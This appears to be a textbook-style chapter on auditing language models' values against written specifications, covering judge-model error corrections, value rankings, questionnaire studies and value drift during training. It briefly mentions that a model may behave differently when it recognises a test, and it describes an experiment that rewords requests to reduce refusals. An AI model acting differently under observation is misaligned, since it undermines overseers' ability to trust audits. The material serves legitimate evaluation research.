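A poor audit result can also come from a fault in the written standard. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults by finding questions on which leading models disagree. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values in *Values in the Wild*. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 wrote a question for each pair, then two variants in which the user leans towards one of the values. In one question, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete outputs, more than 410,000 questions remained.

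Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the questions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues considered direct numerical ratings too unreliable, so they had Claude 4 Opus write a range of possible strategies for each question, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). An automated judge then matched each response to a strategy. If $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$, the disagreement on question $x$ is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value:

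$$D(x)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\mathrm{SD}\big(r_1^v,\dots,r_{12}^v\big)$$

The researchers counted a disagreement of 1.5 or more as high. Twelve models just reach that level when six have a score of 5 and six have a score of 2. If eleven of the twelve have the same score, disagreement is high only when that score is at one end of the scale and the remaining score is at the other. More than 70,000 questions qualified, and 43,960 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates.

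They then tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how those models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and judged every response. A response failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Outcome for the five OpenAI models | Random questions | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
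| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most informative about the Model Spec. If five models give very different answers and the judges reject them all, the spec may leave no acceptable answer. In one of the researchers' examples, helping with a risky request breaks the safety rules, while refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions. However, hard questions could cause both disagreement and failure even if the rules were consistent, so the method is better at finding passages that people should reread than at proving that those passages contradict one another.

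The audit also found gaps. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some offered other safety advice and others offered none, yet the judges passed every response. A compliance score can't distinguish between these answers because the document sets no standard for how helpful a refusal should be.

The judges were a weak point because they often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of responses, o3 35.5 per cent and Gemini 36.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed about 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 52 per cent if they had flagged responses at random at these rates. This gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When one parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 accepted the model's answer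 because it contained nothing false, but Claude rejected it because it left out established science.

The voting rule also affects the failure rate. Among the questions with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7 per cent of the time when judged by majority vote, but 49.4 per cent of the time when one judge's objection was enough.

### A rate, its interval and the judge's errors

Suppose the auditor collects one response to each of 400 conflict scenarios, and a judge model finds that 248 of them, or 62 per cent, put honesty before care as the developer's standard requires. The usual 95 per cent interval for an observed rate $q$ from $n$ independent responses is

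$$q\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}=0.62\pm0.048,$$

or about 57 to 67 per cent. This covers only the luck of the sample. It assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of responses honouring the priority that the judge correctly accepts, and *specificity* is the share of the others that it correctly rejects. If $p$ is the true rate, the judge accepts a share

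$$q=p\cdot\text{sens}+(1-p)(1-\text{spec}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q+\text{spec}-1}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}$$

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the corrected rate is $0.42/0.70=0.60$. If 240 of the 400 responses honour the priority, the judge accepts 216 of them and wrongly accepts 32 of the other 160, which gives the observed total of 248. The correction also divides the width of the interval by 0.70, so the new interval is about 53 to 67 per cent.

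The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, but it is larger at other rates. With this judge, a model that always honoured the priority would score 90 per cent and one that never did would score 20 per cent, so a real difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 7.

The auditor's estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which come from comparing its verdicts with human labels, are also uncertain. If they are based on 100 responses that honour the priority and 100 that don't, the interval widens to about 50 to 70 per cent, and the auditor can no longer be confident that the model honours the priority more than half the time. The labelled responses should come from the model under audit, because the judge may make different mistakes on responses written in another model's style.

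Repeated answers to one prompt also carry less information than answers to different prompts. With $m$ responses to each prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between responses to the same prompt, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Four responses to each of 100 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, give as much information as 160 independent responses. Before any correction for the judge, the interval is 54 to 70 per cent. Repeating prompts helps find those that the model answers inconsistently, but adding new prompts narrows the interval faster.

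### Ranking values by a policy's own choices

An audit of many values needs a way to combine the results for different pairs. The auditor can treat each conflict scenario as a contest between two values and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the outcomes, much as Buyl and colleagues did with people's choices between responses. The policy under audit supplies the choices, and each value $v$ receives a strength $\theta_v$:

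$$P(v\text{ beats }w)=\sigma(\theta_v-\theta_w+bz)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the user's wording favours $v$, −1 if it favours $w$ and 0 if it is neutral, and $b$ measures how much the wording sways the model. Suppose honesty ($v$) beats care ($w$) in 75 per cent of neutral questions but in only 50 per cent of those that lean towards care. Then $b$ and the gap between the two values' strengths both equal $\ln3\approx1.10$, and the formula predicts that honesty will win 90 per cent of the questions that lean towards honesty.

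In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Tim fitted rankings of this kind to the 43,960 high-disagreement questions. The released data cover 3,302 values, so each value appears in only about 27 contests on average. In repeated tests on a held-out tenth of the questions, the rankings correctly predicted 88.1 per cent of contests for Grok-4, 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and between 62 and 64 per cent for GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

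Part of this accuracy may come from contests that are easy to predict. The list includes labels such as "manipulation" and "moral disregard", and a ranking that only put these at the bottom would predict many outcomes. A value may also win a contest when the response mostly opposes both values. In one example, Claude refused to explain how to recover deleted files for a criminal case, and scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for sharing experience. Legal justice wins this contest if the higher score decides it.

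### Whether the ranking predicts other behaviour

Success on held-out questions of the same kind is a weak check, so Tim tried two others. The first used Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, in which one language model holds a long conversation with the model under test and an automated grader scores the result. He tested four models on 20 pairs of values and ran each pair four times. Within each model, the value with the higher strength tended to score higher in conversation, though less reliably for GPT-4.1-mini. Comparisons between models worked for some pairs of models and failed for others.

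The size of the gap between two values' strengths seems to matter. Grok-4's strengths for "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" differ by 7.10, which implies that dramatic craft almost always wins. The gap for GPT-4.1-mini is 1.73, which implies a win rate of about 85 per cent. Tim chose pairs with large predicted differences, so the test can't show how well the rankings predict results for pairs with smaller differences.

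The rankings failed the second check. Tim wrote ten requests that a model might or might not refuse, then reworded them to appeal to values that each model ranked highly. If the rankings described what drives the models' decisions, the models should have refused the reworded requests less often. Overall, they didn't. The one exception was Grok-4 on a second set of requests, which Claude wrote (p = 0.02). With four models and two sets of requests, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

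Tim suggests that training has given the models something like hard rules about refusals that override their other values. A ranking based on strengths can't represent such rules, so an auditor should test prohibitions separately and report each violation rather than averaging them into a score. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Questionnaires, short answers and long answers

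Questionnaires take fewer resources than conversations and allow a direct comparison with people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios. They converted the answers into positions on Schwartz's ten values and compared them with those of about 95,000 World Values Survey participants. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. The two countries furthest apart differed by 0.484 on the researchers' measure, and most models were further than that from the nearest country.

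The study also found that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the population of any country. But a country's variation comes from differences between people, while a model's comes from asking one system repeatedly, so it would be fairer to compare a model with one person who answered many times. This problem doesn't affect the distance between models and people, but part of that distance could come from a tendency to agree with most items, which Ye and colleagues found in models' questionnaire answers.

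Forced choices can make a model look very consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or $5,000. They ran each comparison 20 times, half in each order, and fitted a utility to every outcome. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of held-out choices, whereas Tim's ranking predicted 63.9 per cent of the same model's value contests. The forced-choice format explains at most part of this gap, because the two tests also differ in content and averaging 20 answers removes much of the noise. Still, a model that gives consistent one-letter answers may not give consistent advice.

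In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values models favored in short and long answers. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two actions and the values behind them, drawn from a list of 301. In the short version, a model picked an action, and an algorithm designed to rate players in team games used these choices to estimate how much the model preferred each value. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most important first. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier counted as more preferred. If autonomy first appeared in the second of ten arguments in one answer and the sixth of ten in another, its average position was 0.4.

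The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly in all five model families. Preferences from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched preferences from 5. Post-training made short and long answers somewhat more consistent.

The weak correlation doesn't prove that the models contradict themselves. Choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, and a model may open with a consideration it later rejects. The models were also small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Either way, an auditor should score long advice if that is what users will receive, because multiple-choice results may not carry over.

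### Audits before and after training

An auditor with access to earlier versions of a model can find out which stage of training changed its values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, using 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Each version answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Its labels agreed with the researchers' judgement in 92 of 100 checked cases. The *drift magnitude* is the average probability of a stance after a stage of training minus the average before it.

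Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, changed stances early. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and nearly peaked within the first 9 per cent of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 but hardly changed neutrality. These shifts matched the training data, as about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither dataset was mainly meant to teach values.

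Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the next stage, preference training, usually changes little. The table shows how the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on UltraFeedback. PPO trains the model against a reward model, while SimPO and DPO train it directly on the preference pairs.

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
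| DPO | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| SimPO | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |

"Little" fairly describes the abortion column, but a rise of 0.27 is larger than the rise in support for immigration from fine-tuning on Alpaca. The general pattern may hold, but it isn't a good enough reason for a developer to skip the second audit.

The researchers think this happens because the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets differ mostly in style and seldom in stance. To test this, they had a language model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting response was always the preferred one, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. The choice of algorithm can therefore affect a model's stance as much as the data does.

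Comparisons before and after training are more precise if both versions of the model answer the same prompts. Suppose a model honours the stated priority on 62 per cent of 400 prompts before training and 66 per cent of 400 afterwards. If the two sets of prompts are different, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 4-point change runs from about −3 to 11 points. If the prompts are the same, and the model improved on 40 and got worse on 24, the interval runs from just above 0 to 8 points.

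The audit should also cover values that the training did not target. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, built 29,568 items, each of which combines a situation, a value and an action that expresses or suppresses that value. Models rated the actions before and after an intervention. For an intervention aimed at value $v$, the side effect on another value $w$ is

$$\tilde\delta_v(w)=\frac{\text{average change in }w}{|\text{average change in }v|}$$

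If training raises honesty by 0.2 and lowers care by 0.1, the side effect on care is −0.5, or half a point of care lost for each point of honesty gained. The "tax" is a different quantity. To calculate it, Chen and Shen compute the rank correlation across items between the changes in each pair of Schwartz's ten values, then combine the correlations into one number. A high tax means the values tend to move together from item to item.

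The tax can miss serious damage. If care fell by exactly 0.1 on every item, the change would not vary, so it could not correlate with anything and would add nothing to the tax. An auditor should look at the average side effects first.

The measured taxes were also small. When Chen and Shen steered four models with prompts, the tax ranged from 0.09 to 0.15, while the change in the target value ranged from −0.18 to 0.83. The formula could not give taxes this low if it included each value's perfect correlation with itself, so the researchers evidently left those correlations out. If so, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between two values.

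Chen and Shen also compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on a Qwen model, using each to try to suppress power. They write that fine-tuning achieved the higher gain, but in their table its best result is 0.029, against 0.125 for DPO, and its results are negative at four of six checkpoints. Because fine-tuning barely changed the target value, its results can't show what side effects a larger change would have. The study also measures how models rate actions, so it doesn't show whether their advice to users would change in the same way.

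### Who did the scoring

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested OpenAI's models against OpenAI's document. Three of the five researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, but their judge models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which limits the influence of any one company's judge. A developer that reports on adherence to its own constitution or specification may control every step, from interpreting the values to choosing the judge. Its report should name the judge model, give the judge's error rates against the judgments of people who don't work for the developer, and state how many responses were refusals. A report on which values a model expresses, such as Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up to *Values in the Wild*, does not by itself measure adherence.

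An outsider can check some of this without access to the model. Suppose a developer reports that its model honours a stated priority 95 per cent of the time, and that its judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Correcting for the judge's errors gives $0.75/0.70$, or 107 per cent, which is impossible. A judge with that sensitivity would accept only about 90 per cent of the responses even if every one of them honoured the priority. With several hundred responses, chance could not explain the difference, so the judge's error rates on the audited responses must differ from the published ones. A regulator could then ask for a random sample and have people rescore it.
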